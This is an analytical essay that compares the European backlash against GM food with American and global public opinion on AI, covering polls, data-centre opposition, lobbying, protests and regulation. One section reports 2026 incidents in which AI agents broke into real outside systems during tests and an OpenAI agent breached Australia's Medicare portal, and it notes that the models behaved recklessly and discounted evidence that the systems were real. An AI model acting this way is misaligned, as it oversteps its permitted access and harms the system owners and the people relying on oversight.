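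Others suspect that the largest developers want regulation because it will shut out their rivals. In October 2025, Sacks accused Anthropic of "a sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering". The licences Altman proposed are the best example of a rule that could have worked this way, since OpenAI could have got one more easily than a newcomer. But by 2025 OpenAI was arguing against licences, which suggests that keeping out competitors was not its main aim.

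The accusation also fits Anthropic's later record poorly. SB 53's main duties apply only to developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue, so they don't cover the start-ups that Anthropic would supposedly want to exclude. But the law required little new from Anthropic, which was already publishing much of what it requires. A rule that could delay one of Anthropic's own releases would be a stronger test. SB 1047 is the nearest case so far, and Anthropic asked for weaker enforcement, then gave the amended bill guarded support.

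## What does the public think of AI, and how have the companies responded?

More Americans dislike AI than like it, although about half of them now use chatbots. AI companies have responded with essays, advertisements and money for towns near their data centres. It is too early to say whether any of this has changed people's minds, because pollsters did most of their surveys before the main campaigns began.

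### What Americans tell pollsters

Between 22 and 28 June 2026, the Pew Research Center (2026), an American polling organisation, asked 3,488 adults whether "the increased use of artificial intelligence (AI) in daily life" made them feel more excited than concerned, more concerned than excited, or both equally. *Young adults in the U.S. are increasingly wary of AI* (McClain and Park, 2026) reports that 52 percent were more concerned, up from 37 percent in 2021, and only 9 percent were more excited.

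Pew's yearly surveys show that concern about AI has risen since 2021, but nearly all the rise came between the 2022 and 2023 surveys, when ChatGPT was new. Concern has hardly changed since then, while many more people have started using AI. These figures don't support the claim in Tangermann's *The AI Industry Has Fumbled Its Public Image So Badly* (2026) that "the more people see of AI, the less they trust it". Although the total has been steady, there has been a large change in who is worried.

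| Year | All adults more concerned than excited | Ages 18–29 | Ages 50–64 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2021 | 37% | 31% | 41% |
| 2022 | 38% | 29% | 43% |
| 2023 | 52% | 42% | 59% |
| 2024 | 51% | 39% | 56% |
| 2025 | 50% | 47% | 52% |
| 2026 | 52% | 55% | 47% |

Three years ago people in their fifties and early sixties were much more worried than people in their twenties, and now they are less worried. The figures for a single age group are less precise than the overall figure, but shifts this large are unlikely to be due to chance.

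Gallup and Bentley University ask Americans whether AI does more harm than good. *Americans Cool Toward AI* (Gallup, 2026) reports that 40 percent said it did in 2023, 31 percent in 2025 and 39 percent in 2026. Gallup's and Pew's results therefore differ on whether overall opinion worsened in the past year, but both show young adults becoming more negative. In Gallup's survey, the share of under-30s who see more harm than good rose from 27 percent in 2024 to 47 percent in 2026.

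The public has also become more negative about some uses of AI. In March 2026, 64 percent of adults told Quinnipiac University (2026) that AI would do more harm than good in education, up ten points from a year earlier.

The answer options that a survey offers affect these results. Roser (2026) compared five recent surveys in *No matter how you ask, more Americans are negative than positive* and found that many people pick a middle answer when one is offered, which lowers the share who answer positively. In all five surveys, though, more people were negative than positive.

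The same problem arises in polls on the speed of AI development. In a poll for The Economist on 9–11 May 2026, 71 percent of Americans said AI was moving too fast (YouGov, *Most Americans say artificial intelligence (AI) development moving too fast*, 2026). Three weeks later, YouGov (2026) put the figure at 65 percent. Opinion may not have changed. The three answers in the first poll add up to 100 percent, so people apparently could not say they were unsure, whereas in the second poll about one in eight gave none of those answers. *Americans and AI 2026* (Gottfried, Bishop and colleagues, 2026) reports a figure of 63 percent from a February Pew survey that offered "not sure". In all three polls, a clear majority said AI was moving too fast.

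Americans' trust in AI companies has stayed low. In Pew's February survey of 5,119 adults, 59 percent had little or no confidence in American companies to develop and use AI responsibly, the same as in 2024. But Democrats had become more distrustful and Republicans less so. Rutgers University's *Americans Use Artificial Intelligence, but They Don't Want It in Charge* reports a similar shift in a survey the university led. Between late 2024 and summer 2026, the share confident that AI would act in the public interest fell from 56 to 44 percent among Democrats and rose from 45 to 56 percent among Republicans. President Trump's enthusiasm for AI may well explain the shift. Majorities in both parties still want strict regulation.

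### Opinion in other countries

Americans are more negative about AI than most people. Gallup interviewed about 1,000 people in each of 37 countries between April and July 2026, in a study for Microsoft, which sells AI. In 34 of the countries, more adults felt positive about AI than negative (Chalfant, 2026, *Adults worldwide feel more positive on AI, poll finds*). The exceptions were the United States, Egypt and Palestine (Gault, 2026, *Americans Fear AI Will Make the World Worse, Love It Anyway*).

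Pablo Diego-Rosell, a senior scientist at Gallup, told Gault that the Netherlands, Canada, Britain, New Zealand, Ireland and Malta also ranked near the top for worry, and that this "appears to be a uniquely Western phenomenon". That is a bold conclusion, because he had not yet seen results from Germany or France.

An earlier survey suggests that the West is divided too. In August 2025, people in English-speaking countries were more negative than western Europeans about AI's effects in all 17 areas of life surveyed, according to YouGov's *English-speaking Western countries more negative about AI than Western Europeans*. On creative culture, Britons who expected harm outnumbered those who expected benefits by 25 points, while in Spain optimists led by 30 points. The share of people who used AI in their private lives ranged from 54 to 71 percent across the countries, so differences in use probably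 don't explain a gap that wide.

People in Asian countries tend to view AI more favourably. Singapore and China were far more optimistic than the United States in Gallup's study, according to Begeek's *IA : aux États-Unis, même les usagers quotidiens restent inquiets* (2026). Stanford HAI's *Public Opinion* (2026) also counts Southeast Asians among the most optimistic, and reports that more than 80 percent of people in Malaysia, Thailand, Indonesia and Singapore expect AI to change their lives profoundly within five years. That figure doesn't necessarily show optimism, since people may dread the change they expect.

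Optimism about AI doesn't extend to work. A Pew survey of 37 countries, reported in *Globally, More People Expect AI to Cause Job Loss Than Growth* (Lippert, 2026), found widespread pessimism about AI's effects on jobs and economic inequality.

### Why people use what they dislike

Pew found that 49 percent of American adults used chatbots in February 2026, up from 33 percent in 2024, though it changed the question slightly between those years. In the Rutgers survey, the share of respondents who had ever used a major AI tool rose from 50 to 72 percent in under two years. ChatGPT reached a billion monthly users in May 2026, according to *Media Monitor* (2026), which summarises an article in MIT Technology Review.

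AI's users and its critics are partly different people, but the two groups overlap a good deal. Diego-Rosell reports that frequent users tend to trust AI more and worry less, though he doesn't know whether using AI reassures people or whether people who already trust it use it more. *How opinions and use of AI differ by age* (Gottfried, Bishop and colleagues, 2026) shows that adults under 30 are the most likely of any age group to use chatbots, at 66 percent, and the most likely to expect AI to harm society, at 48 percent. Since only 34 percent of these young adults don't use chatbots, at least 14 percent must both use them and expect harm. In the Rutgers survey, 48 percent of daily users were worried about AI, compared with 50 percent of all adults.

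Nearly a third of employed adults told the Rutgers researchers that their job requires them to use AI, but 68 percent of all adults used it for personal purposes.

Fear for jobs is a better-supported explanation. In YouGov's early May poll, 74 percent of people who were very worried about AI replacing jobs their families depend on were pessimistic about AI's long-term effects, compared with 35 percent of those who were not worried at all. The link could run the other way, since people who already dislike AI may be more inclined to worry about jobs. Pew's figures for young adults fit the explanation, because the share expecting job losses rose from 61 to 73 percent in the same two years that their general concern rose. But people over 65 are the least likely to expect job losses and the most likely to be more concerned than excited about AI, so they must have other worries.

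According to MIT Technology Review, people mostly resent companies' efforts to push AI into every part of life. The economist Paul Krugman, in *Why Does Everyone Hate AI?*, also argues that many people feel AI is being forced on them. This is plausible, since 60 percent of Americans read the AI summaries that search engines now put above their results, and presumably few of them asked for the feature. *Why office workers are turning against AI* (Merchant, 2026) describes an analysis of workers' reviews on the jobs website Glassdoor. Senior managers, who usually decide whether staff must use AI, wrote about it most favourably, and insurance claims adjusters were among the most hostile. But claims adjusters may also fear losing their jobs, and people who post reviews are not a random sample. People in these polls were not asked directly whether they resented being pushed to use AI.

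People may find AI useful and still worry about its effects. According to Pew, 30 percent of American adults say chatbots help their productivity and only 5 percent say they hurt it. More people expect AI to be bad for society (40 percent) than for them personally (31 percent). A student, for example, can get help from a chatbot with her essays and still fear that companies will use one instead of hiring her.

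### Data centres

Public opposition to AI is strongest when it comes to data centres. In March 2026, 71 percent of Americans said they would oppose an AI data centre in their area, including 48 percent who would strongly oppose it, according to Gallup's *Americans Oppose AI Data Centers in Their Area*. In the same survey, 53 percent said they would oppose a local nuclear power plant, and that figure has never exceeded 63 percent since Gallup began asking in 2001.

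Gallup had not asked about data centres before, so it could not show a trend. The Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Opposition to local data centers rises sharply* (2026) reports that opposition to local data centres rose from 49 percent in a survey that ended in March to 61 percent among 1,320 adults questioned between 16 June and 19 July, while the share who thought the government had done too little to regulate AI stayed at 68 percent.

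This suggests that people can turn against data centres without changing their minds about AI. In Gallup's follow-up survey, half of the opponents mentioned the resources that data centres use, especially water and electricity. About a fifth mentioned traffic, crowding or other effects on local life, and a similar share mentioned costs such as higher utility bills. Fewer mentioned concerns about AI itself. Many of these people would presumably object to any building that used so much power, so the 71 percent figure is a poor measure of how many Americans oppose AI.

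Opposition to data centres still matters to AI developers, who need the computing power. Axios' *An AI hate wave is here* (2026) reports that a record number of data centre projects were cancelled in the first three months of 2026 amid local resistance. Analysts at the bank Morgan Stanley called public pushback an emerging "binding constraint".

Data centres have also divided Republicans. Trump accused communities that block them of choosing poverty, according to TechRadar's *69% of Americans oppose local AI data centers in 2026 poll* (2026). But in August the committee that runs his party's Senate campaigns warned AI companies that data centres were hurting the party's chances in Ohio, as Сизов (2026) reports in *ШІ не може завоювати прихильність людей*, a Ukrainian article based on American news coverage.

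### Protests, a bill and a lawsuit

People who campaign against a data centre usually want to protect their town, but other groups want to stop AI itself. PauseAI, founded in 2023, demonstrates and lobbies for an international halt to the training of more powerful models. Members of Stop AI, a smaller group, have blocked the entrance to OpenAI's offices in San Francisco.

Their demands have reached Congress. In September 2026 Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act. It would outlaw superintelligent AI and any system with certain "precursor" traits, pause the development of advanced AI and create a federal Department of Artificial Intelligence. *Bernie Sanders' 'Superintelligence' Ban Would Criminalize Today's AI*, published in the libertarian magazine Reason in November 2026, objects that the ban would cover systems people already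 use. The bill has not passed. Casar has since said his priority for the new Congress is a narrower ban, on AI that builds better AI.

On 12 November the consumer group Public Citizen and other nonprofits sued OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and SpaceX's AI division in San Francisco. They want the court to block further development of the most advanced models. California has no law against building such models, so the groups rely on its laws against unfair business practices. According to Claims Journal's *OpenAI, Google, Anthropic Hit With Lawsuit Seeking Halt to Frontier AI Development* (November 2026), they cite the company leaders' own warnings that the technology could threaten humanity.

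### Warnings, promises and inevitability

Those warnings go back several years. In May 2023 the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind signed a statement that compared the risk of human extinction from AI to pandemics and nuclear war. Two years later Anthropic's Dario Amodei said AI could eliminate half of entry-level office jobs within five years.

Some rival executives blame these warnings for the public's hostility. Krugman reports that Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, told the Wall Street Journal that companies can't say "all white-collar jobs are gone and this could even be a weapon" and then demand power for their data centres. Mark Zuckerberg of Meta wrote in August 2026 that he was surprised to find developers' discourse "so filled with doom", according to *Clueless AI CEOs Still Baffled Why Everybody's So Mad About AI* (Wilkins, 2026). Krugman agrees that the warnings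 backfired and regards them as a marketing strategy.

The polls neither confirm nor rule out this explanation. Concern jumped between Pew's 2022 and 2023 surveys, but people were discovering ChatGPT at the same time. In the year after Amodei's prediction about entry-level jobs, concern rose by only two points overall but by eight among young adults, who would lose those jobs. Nadella and Zuckerberg also sell AI and would benefit from a more cheerful public. Whether a warning is bad for business doesn't affect whether it is true, and an executive who believes his product could be catastrophic would be deceiving people if he kept quiet about it.

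Zuckerberg prefers to promise abundance, and wrote in the same essay that "the abundance of the future can be shared by everyone". He was addressing a common doubt, since 64 percent of Americans had told YouGov in May that AI was unlikely to create economic gains that benefit everyone. But they may distrust the people making the promise just as much. Сизов cites a CNBC poll in which most adults aged 18 to 34 did not trust nine leading figures in AI to act responsibly.

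Companies also present AI as inevitable. In *Down with AI doom*, Devlin (2026), a professor at King's College London whose institute has studied resistance to AI in Britain, objects that such talk makes human decisions look like fate. She thinks people are frustrated at having no say in how companies develop and use the technology. Talk of inevitability may persuade a business to buy AI before its competitors do, but it does not reassure worried citizens. It is also hard to reconcile with the companies' own proposals, since Altman and Brockman's plan for agreed limits depends on developers being able to choose to slow down.

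### Advertisements and local offers

In July 2026 Meta was running a one-minute advertisement with the message that the "future is for everyone". Anthropic instead acknowledged people's unease in its advertisement for its Claude models, telling them there was "hope in hard questions".

Wilkins (2026), in *The AI Industry Has Acted So Badly*, says much of the public is rejecting these messages without considering them. The polls he cites can't show that, because Pew and Gallup conducted them in February and March, months before he wrote about the advertisements. Even a later general opinion poll could not isolate the advertisements' effect, as was true of Monsanto's in 1998. Wilkins also rounds Gallup's 71 percent up to three-quarters.

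Companies have started to offer more concrete benefits to communities near data centres. Сизов, citing the Wall Street Journal, lists job guarantees and investment in clean water, and in one Louisiana parish where Meta is building a data centre, teachers received bonuses of $50,000. The job guarantees could strengthen existing support, since 55 percent of people who favoured a local data centre in Gallup's follow-up survey mentioned jobs. The water investment addresses one of the opponents' main complaints. Teacher bonuses make the project more welcome to some residents but do nothing about electricity bills or water. Nobody has yet shown how much any of these offers reduces opposition.

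### Agents in other people's computers

In 2026, AI agents (systems that carry out tasks with little supervision) from several companies got into outsiders' computers. An incident like that could become a trigger event, as mad cow disease did in Britain.

Between 30 July and 9 September Anthropic disclosed four cases in which its models had broken into real systems during cybersecurity tests. The testers had told the models they were in a simulation, but a configuration error had connected them to the internet. In *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (September 2026), Anthropic says the models behaved recklessly and discounted evidence that the systems were real, but did not try to hide what they had done. Meta and Google confirmed similar break-ins during tests of their own models, according to CNN (August 2026) and The Indian Express (September 2026).

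OpenAI had published 19 cases of misbehaviour by its agents by mid-October, according to Fortune's *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents* (October 2026). Most dated from May or June. The most politically damaging incident was in June, when an agent breached a data portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. The Australian government did not learn of the breach until September. The prime minister called the direct effects minor but the incident "completely unacceptable", according to Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (November 2026).

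These disclosures came too late for the main American opinion surveys. Pew finished its interviews on 28 June and Annenberg on 19 July. The Rutgers researchers stopped collecting answers on 1 August, two days after Anthropic's first disclosure. They found that the share of Americans angry about AI had risen from 19 percent in late 2024 to 30 percent. Gault mentions news of AI "breaking containment" in discussing why Americans are so gloomy, but Gallup finished interviewing in July, so most of that news cannot have influenced its results.

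## Which patterns from GM food carry over to AI developers?

AI developers have repeated much of what the GM companies did. But AI has nothing quite like the European supermarkets, a handful of buyers who could drop the product cheaply and make their suppliers drop it too.

### Earlier comparisons

As early as 1984, two years after scientists made the first genetically modified plant, Edward Dickson wrote in AI Magazine that the "budding artificial intelligence industry" could learn from how companies had commercialised genetic engineering. According to the Niskanen Center, an American think tank, he also thought both industries might face a public backlash.

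Sample (2017), in *Artificial intelligence risks GM-style public backlash, experts warn*, reported that researchers wanted much more oversight of AI to prevent a backlash like the one against GM crops. The libertarian magazine *Reason* instead blames isolated events and a "fear-based narrative" for the decline of American nuclear power and the slow progress of GM crops, and says AI could be held back in the same way.

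The most detailed comparison is by Charlie Harrison, who asked in 2023 whether protests could bring about a pause in AI development led by the United States. He spent 70 to 80 hours reading about the GM dispute and surveyed six historians, then spent about ten more hours on lessons for AI. He chose GM crops because powerful companies expected to profit from them, and because campaigners stopped them in Europe without a disaster to point to. He disclosed that he had taken part in several AI protests.

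In the companion essay *Efficacy of AI Activism*, Harrison (2023) estimated that protests had raised the chance of Europe's moratorium by 30 to 50 percentage points. He had first defined this effect as if the protests had made the moratorium certain, but changed the definition after a reader, Jobst Heitzig, pointed out the mistake. The range is still an informed guess. He also looked for cases in which protest might have mattered, so his essay cannot show how often protests fail.

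Other readers objected that the GM protesters had been wrong about the science. Harrison replied that campaigners can learn tactics from people whose aims they reject. Another reader, Michael Dello, pointed out that Europe turned against GM crops after companies had started selling them. With an AI system more capable than people, he said, it might be too late to stop it once it was in use. Harrison agreed that such a system would have to be stopped before release.

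### Lobbyists and allies

In 2023 Harrison thought AI companies were probably spending less on lobbying than biotechnology companies had, though he warned that this could soon change. The best-known figures for biotechnology come from Food & Water Watch, an American group that campaigns against GM food. It found that food and farm biotechnology companies and their trade associations spent $572 million on lobbying and campaign contributions over about a decade (Common Dreams, *Biotechnology Industry Spends Over Half a Billion Pushing Controversial Projects*, 2010). The companies had hired at least 13 former members of Congress as lobbyists.

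| Who spent it | When | Amount |
|---|---|---|
| Food and farm biotechnology companies and associations, including some campaign contributions | 1999 | $35 million |
| The same | 2009 | $71 million |
| All clients paying for AI-related lobbying | 2025 | Almost $130 million |
| OpenAI, Anthropic and Nvidia | January 2024 to September 2026 | About $37 million |

The biotechnology figures are from IVN's *Biotech lobbying dollars have secured market for genetically modified foods, study suggests*. Pesticide Action Network's *Half a billion & 300+ lobbyists* reports that spending stayed between $30 million and $40 million a year until about 2006, so most of the growth came well after Europe's moratorium. The 2025 total is from Bloomberg Government's *AI Influence Spending Booms, Signaling Monumental Clashes Ahead*, and the last figure is from the Project On Government Oversight.

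Spending on AI lobbying in 2025 was therefore nearly four times what biotechnology lobbying cost in 1999, or about twice as much after adjusting for inflation. But Microsoft, Meta and Google spent the most. OpenAI, Anthropic and Nvidia together spent about as much in almost three years as the biotechnology industry did in 1999. Harrison's judgement is out of date for the AI industry as a whole but still holds for the newer companies.

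The gap in political donations is wider. The Alliance for Better Foods, a group of 38 trade associations that promoted GM food, reported that its members gave $676,000 to members of Congress in the first nine months of 1999, according to IATP. AI companies and their backers gave more than $180 million before the 2026 midterms. The Campaign Legal Center explains that the Supreme Court's 2010 *Citizens United* decision had opened the way to unlimited spending by outside groups. It adds that AI donors were following a model that cryptocurrency companies had recently developed.

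Spending more did not win the argument for either industry. Monsanto lost in Europe despite its advertising and lobbying, and Leading the Future, the super PAC network that wants light AI regulation, lost most of its contested races.

Harrison thought the main obstacle to a pause was a lack of political allies, and could find few powerful politicians who wanted one. That has changed somewhat. Senator Bernie Sanders, an independent who sides with the Democrats, and Representative Greg Casar, a Democrat, have introduced a bill to pause advanced AI development, and the Democrats take control of Congress in January 2027. But most Democrats have not endorsed a pause, and President Trump could veto one.

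European campaigners against GM crops needed less help from political allies than opponents of American AI developers do. A GM crop could not go on sale in the EU without approval, so five governments could keep it out by blocking a vote. An American developer needs no approval to release a model, so opponents have to get a law passed to stop it, and developers can continue while politicians disagree.

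### Is AI more like the railways?

In a December 2023 comment on Harrison's essay, Mikhail Samin argued that GM crops were the wrong comparison. He said no earlier campaign had faced companies able to spend tens of billions of dollars on lobbying, or a technology that governments considered so important to national competitiveness. He wrote that AI was "more like railroads" and that campaigners could easily learn the wrong lessons from GM crops and nuclear power. He preferred to compare AI with the chemicals that damaged the ozone layer, which governments restricted after scientists agreed on the danger.

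Harrison answered that companies' actual spending matters more than how much they could spend. He also pointed out that countries have given up strategically important technology before. Sweden abandoned its nuclear weapons programme in the 1960s, although some of its politicians thought the weapons were vital to national security.

AI has since become a much bigger business, which strengthens Samin's point about money. According to City Journal, a conservative American magazine, the ten largest listed AI companies were worth $25 trillion in May 2026. The magazine expects the computing infrastructure behind AI and the internet to become the largest thing people have ever built.

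But size does not always protect an industry. AI Impacts' *Muddling Along Is More Likely Than Dystopia* points out that heavy regulation can stop one industry while the rest of the economy advances. Its main example is nuclear power, once expected to be the power of the future. Between 1978 and 2023, the United States opened no nuclear plant whose construction had begun in that period.

Biscuit makers could replace GM soya with ordinary soya, and power companies could burn coal and gas instead of using nuclear power. American farmers in the nineteenth century had no substitute for the railways. They campaigned against the freight rates, and in 1887 Congress created a commission to regulate them, but hardly anyone proposed doing without railways. If AI becomes as hard to replace as the railways were, a backlash is more likely to change the terms on which companies sell it than to keep it off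 the market.

### Asking for rules, then resisting them

Monsanto asked for federal rules in the mid-1980s, when it had no GM crops to sell. Its position changed as it got closer to having to comply, and once it had crops to sell, it pressed for a quick route to market. A company can benefit from the promise of strict regulation years before it has to submit a product to a regulator.

OpenAI changed its position in a similar way. It was already selling ChatGPT when Sam Altman asked the Senate to require licences in 2023, but he wanted the requirement to apply to far more capable models that nobody had built yet. By 2025, when he opposed government approval before release, the company was much closer to building them. Brookings' *The coming AI backlash will shape future regulation* (2025) says Altman told senators that there was no need for regulation, which overstates his opposition.

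*Artificial Guarantees*, a list of broken promises compiled by the campaign group ControlAI, makes the same charge against Anthropic. It contrasts Dario Amodei's call for governments to require testing and audits with his company's lobbying against a California bill to require them. Anthropic weakened that bill, but it then gave the amended version guarded support and endorsed California's next bill, so the pattern fits OpenAI better than Anthropic.

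Neither reversal has clearly affected public opinion. Few European shoppers could have known what Monsanto had asked of the Reagan administration. Altman testified in public, so critics can easily compare his 2023 and 2025 testimony, but no poll has tested whether many people care about the change.

### When self-policing fails

The StarLink maize affair embarrassed Aventis because the company was supposed to keep the maize out of human food and campaigners caught its failure.

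AI developers are also responsible for most of their own precautions, and those have failed. In August 2026, OpenAI described a two-week pause in training and new security controls after a hack involving Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models (Kahn, 2026, *David Sacks says Anthropic’s Dario Amodei wants a ‘DMV for AI’*). By December, companies had promised the White House controls to stop their models from entering other people's systems. This response resembles the one after StarLink, when officials addressed the particular failure and left the rest of the system alone.

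Outsiders have more trouble detecting problems at AI companies than they did with GM food. Anyone could buy taco shells and have a laboratory test them, but people outside an AI company cannot see what happens in its internal tests. Anthropic itself disclosed its models' break-ins, and the Australian government took months to learn that an OpenAI agent had breached its Medicare portal.

Historians who studied nuclear weapons, biotechnology and lie detectors conclude in *Novel Technologies and the Choices We Make* (Issues in Science and Technology) that self-policing by experts is "never enough" to earn public trust. The StarLink case supports a more limited conclusion, because it discredited one company's precautions but American farmers planted more GM maize the following year.

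### Treating worry as ignorance

GM companies assumed that people who understood the science would accept the food. They were wrong because many objections were about choice or who controlled the seed, which safety data could not address.

Some AI executives also talk as if public opposition were mainly a communication problem. OpenAI's policy chief, Chris Lehane, blamed "doomers", anger on social media and negative coverage for weakening public support, according to Raw Story's *Industry giants panicking as opposition to AI intensifies with unprecedented speed*. Axios' *The new existential threat to AI* (2026) reports that AI chief executives privately complain they cannot find a message that changes opinion fast enough.

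Better messaging may not do much to reduce public worry about AI. Americans under 30 use chatbots more than any other age group and are also the most likely to expect AI to harm society, so unfamiliarity cannot explain their worry. Many worried people are repeating what executives have told them. For example, Fortune (2026) reported that Mustafa Suleyman, who runs Microsoft's AI division, predicted that AI would automate most white-collar tasks within 12 to 18 months.

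### Who gains and who bears the risk

The first GM crops helped farmers but gave shoppers no benefit they could see, so shoppers had little reason to accept any risk.

The GM pattern fits AI products poorly because AI companies' customers notice a benefit. A person who gave up chatbots would lose help with letters or homework.

This pattern fits data centres much better. People who live near one may face higher electricity bills and more traffic, while most of the benefit goes to users elsewhere. They could block a data centre's construction and still use chatbots. Workers are somewhere in between, since the same person may use AI at home and lose her job to it.

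### One company's conduct

British shoppers could not tell Monsanto's soya from anyone else's, so those who disliked the company could only avoid its soya by avoiding all GM food.

People know which chatbot they are using, and some switched in early 2026 after Anthropic refused to let the Pentagon use its models for autonomous weapons or mass surveillance of Americans and OpenAI took the deal. According to *I Was Wrong About Anthropic*, a Tech Trenches blog post, public anger at OpenAI sent Anthropic's Claude to the top of Apple's App Store overnight. The post adds that the American military was still using Claude to analyse intelligence during a bombing campaign, so the two companies may have differed less than Claude's new customers thought.

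OpenAI seems to have treated its reputation as a competitive problem. Transformer's *The two fronts in the OpenAI and Anthropic battle* describes OpenAI's charitable donations and its closure of Sora, its video product, as partly a response to falling behind Anthropic in public opinion. Zeneca, by contrast, gained no lasting protection from labelling its tomato paste honestly.

An AI company can still suffer for its rivals' mistakes when people are not choosing between brands. A town that distrusts technology companies may refuse a data centre whoever owns it, and a law passed after one developer's accident would apply to the others.

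### A patchwork of local rules

Vermont's labelling law pushed food manufacturers to accept a national one, and national bans in Europe pushed seed companies to accept strict EU rules.

AI developers already want national rules to replace state rules. Members of Congress have introduced at least 99 AI bills since January 2025, and about half aim to reduce harms, according to a count cited by the Project On Government Oversight.

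The history of GM food does not predict how strict a national AI law would be. In Europe, companies accepted stronger rules because hostile governments could keep their crops off the market. In the United States, food companies got a weak label in place of Vermont's plainly worded one. So far AI developers have been in the stronger position, because state laws do not block the sale of their products. New York rewrote its AI safety act to resemble California's weaker one.

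### Trigger events

Mad cow disease damaged public acceptance of GM food because it discredited official assurances about food safety when many Europeans already had doubts and campaigners were ready to use the crisis.

Something similar happens on a small scale with data centres. In Janesville, Wisconsin, residents remember the General Motors car plant that closed and left an estimated $30 million of contamination. A data centre developer had nothing to do with that, but according to the technology newsletter Gradient Flow, people judge the developer's promises by that experience.

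No unrelated scandal has yet turned the American public against AI. Harrison thought a trigger could be something symbolic, such as mass redundancies or a strike by AI safety researchers. Most plausible triggers in 2026 directly involve AI, including the break-ins by AI agents. AI companies would find such an event harder to dismiss than Monsanto found mad cow disease. The underlying problem would also be easier to fix, since a developer can improve its own security, whereas Monsanto could not have made British beef safe.

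### Looking for AI's supermarket

Rachel Schurman attributed the campaigners' success in Europe to the structure of the food industry, in which a few large chains had brands to protect and could replace GM ingredients cheaply. Harrison doubted that a boycott could stop AI, because people use it for so many purposes and often pay nothing. He also thought developers cared little about short-term profit, though that is less true now that they have large revenues and investors expect returns.

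Some of AI developers' business customers, such as consumer brands, have a reason to avoid AI. Heritage Radio Network's *What does the AI backlash mean for the food industry?* (2026) says 61 percent of people prefer brands that do not use it, but does not name the survey. MediaPost's *Booed Off Stage* (2026) describes customers' anger at algorithms that adjust prices to get as much as possible from each shopper. A restaurant can easily replace AI-generated images with photographs of its own food, and a shop can charge everyone the same price.

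But customers cannot see most of what a business does with AI. A bank that uses it to write software would lose money by stopping and gain little credit with the public. Shops similarly withdrew GM tomato paste, which customers could see on the shelf, but mostly came to accept GM animal feed. Businesses can also switch developers more easily than they can give up AI, so pressure may change which developer they buy from.

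Local opponents of data centres have more power. They blocked or delayed at least 48 projects worth $156 billion in 2025, and a record 20 were cancelled in the first quarter of 2026, according to Raw Story. The Week's *Will the data center backlash halt AI’s advance?* reports that some states and cities are banning data centres.

A town can refuse a data centre and still use AI, much as a supermarket could refuse GM soya and still sell biscuits. But the developer can usually build elsewhere. Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Meta planned to invest about $700 billion in 2026, according to B2B News' *Public turns against AI as data centre backlash grows* (2026). The $156 billion covers a different year and includes projects that may yet go ahead, so it is hard to tell how much the opposition has slowed construction. The effect would grow quickly if many states refused data centres at once.

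The opponents also want something different from AI safety campaigners. Brookings' *Data center backlash signals a fight over AI power* (2026) describes these disputes as a proxy for anxiety about AI's effects on jobs and daily life, but opponents surveyed by Gallup mostly cited water, electricity and local disruption. A company could address many of those complaints without changing its models. By March 2026, OpenAI, Google, Meta and others had pledged to cover their data centres' energy costs, according to Fortune (2026). Offering more money can backfire, though. Gradient Flow reports that some residents take a larger payment as evidence that the company is buying consent. After one township voted 4–1 against rezoning land for a data centre, the developer sued, and the township settled.

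An insurer can exclude AI from a policy and still sell the rest, so it would lose little business by refusing to cover AI. Such refusals would put pressure on developers only if courts were likely to award large damages against them and they needed insurance to pay. The largest technology companies could probably pay for many losses themselves. A lack of coverage would more easily deter a hospital or small software company from using AI.

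**Investors.** Monsanto gave up sterile seeds, probably in part because its share price was falling. OpenAI and Anthropic may also be exposed to pressure from investors, because they need outside money to build data centres and were valued at close to $1 trillion while still spending more cash than they took in, as a commentary in The Manila Times (2026) points out. Although one fund can easily buy something else, investors as a group cannot easily avoid AI because it makes up so much of the stock market, and most will sell only if they expect lower profits. Axios' *How the AI backlash could cost investors* (2026) cites both the Luddites and nuclear power as precedents, which leaves the outcome open.

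Employees of AI developers have already changed some decisions. In 2018, after 3,000 Google employees signed a letter against a military AI project called Maven, the company announced that it would not renew the contract. Pressure from OpenAI's employees also preceded Greg Brockman's withdrawal from political giving. Experienced researchers are hard to replace and can move to a rival. Axios' *AI insiders are sounding the alarm* (2026) describes several resignations over safety, but it also reports that AI models had begun building new products themselves. If models take over more research, staff will have less power to object.

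Data centre sites are the closest match to the supermarkets, but employees may have more influence over safety. The supermarkets were effective because a few companies could close most of a market by changing their buying policies. Neither data centre sites nor employees offer that kind of power.

### How AI differs

ChatGPT alone has about a billion monthly users, who would notice if a government took it away. That makes a ban on current products much less likely than Europe's rejection of GM soya was. This popularity gives developers less protection against limits on future models, since people would keep the ones they already use.

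Transformer's *History suggests the AI backlash will fail* argues that a technology usually wins when far more people gain from it than lose. The Luddites, skilled English textile workers who smashed machines in the 1810s, numbered no more than a few thousand in an industry that employed up to a million, and most people wanted the cheaper cloth. But according to the article, AI threatens lawyers, doctors and writers, who have much more political influence than the Luddites had, and it could cause more severe disruption. History is a weaker guide to AI if the people who lose from it are numerous and powerful.

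AI developers warn that their product could be catastrophic, which no GM company did. Gioino (2026) argues in *What Anthropic's Dario Amodei can learn from the airline industry's painful lesson* that airlines learned not to bring up passengers' fears about safety, because doing so reminds people of the danger. That may be good advice on advertising, but airlines can keep quiet about crashes partly because governments inspect aircraft and investigate accidents. If an AI company stopped issuing warnings before such a system existed, it would be asking for trust it had not earned.

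Rivalry with China gives American politicians a reason to tolerate risks from AI that they would not accept in a food ingredient. GM crops had much less strategic importance. The rivalry is the biggest reason to doubt that a European-style moratorium on AI could happen in the United States, but it is less of an obstacle to audits or disclosure, which need not slow developers much.

The evidence of harm also differs. Reviewers found no substantiated case of harm to human health from the GM foods on sale, while AI developers have confirmed that their models broke into outside systems. Critics of AI therefore do not have to rely on hypothetical dangers. But both sides can investigate and fix a specific failure, which was not possible with a vague fear of unnatural food.

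AI products also change far more quickly than GM crops. Spanish farmers still grow a GM maize that the EU approved in 1998, but a safety report on an AI model may be out of date within months, so regulators would have to check how a company tests its models as well as the models themselves. Public opinion could also change quickly in either direction as people find new uses for AI or see new failures.

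### What people think the industry should learn

Some people draw the lesson that companies should welcome binding rules early. The philosopher Wolf (2022) argues in *Public Trust and Biotech Innovation* that a good regulatory system should promote justified trust as well as reduce risks. Kahn adds that many industries thrive under safety regulation.

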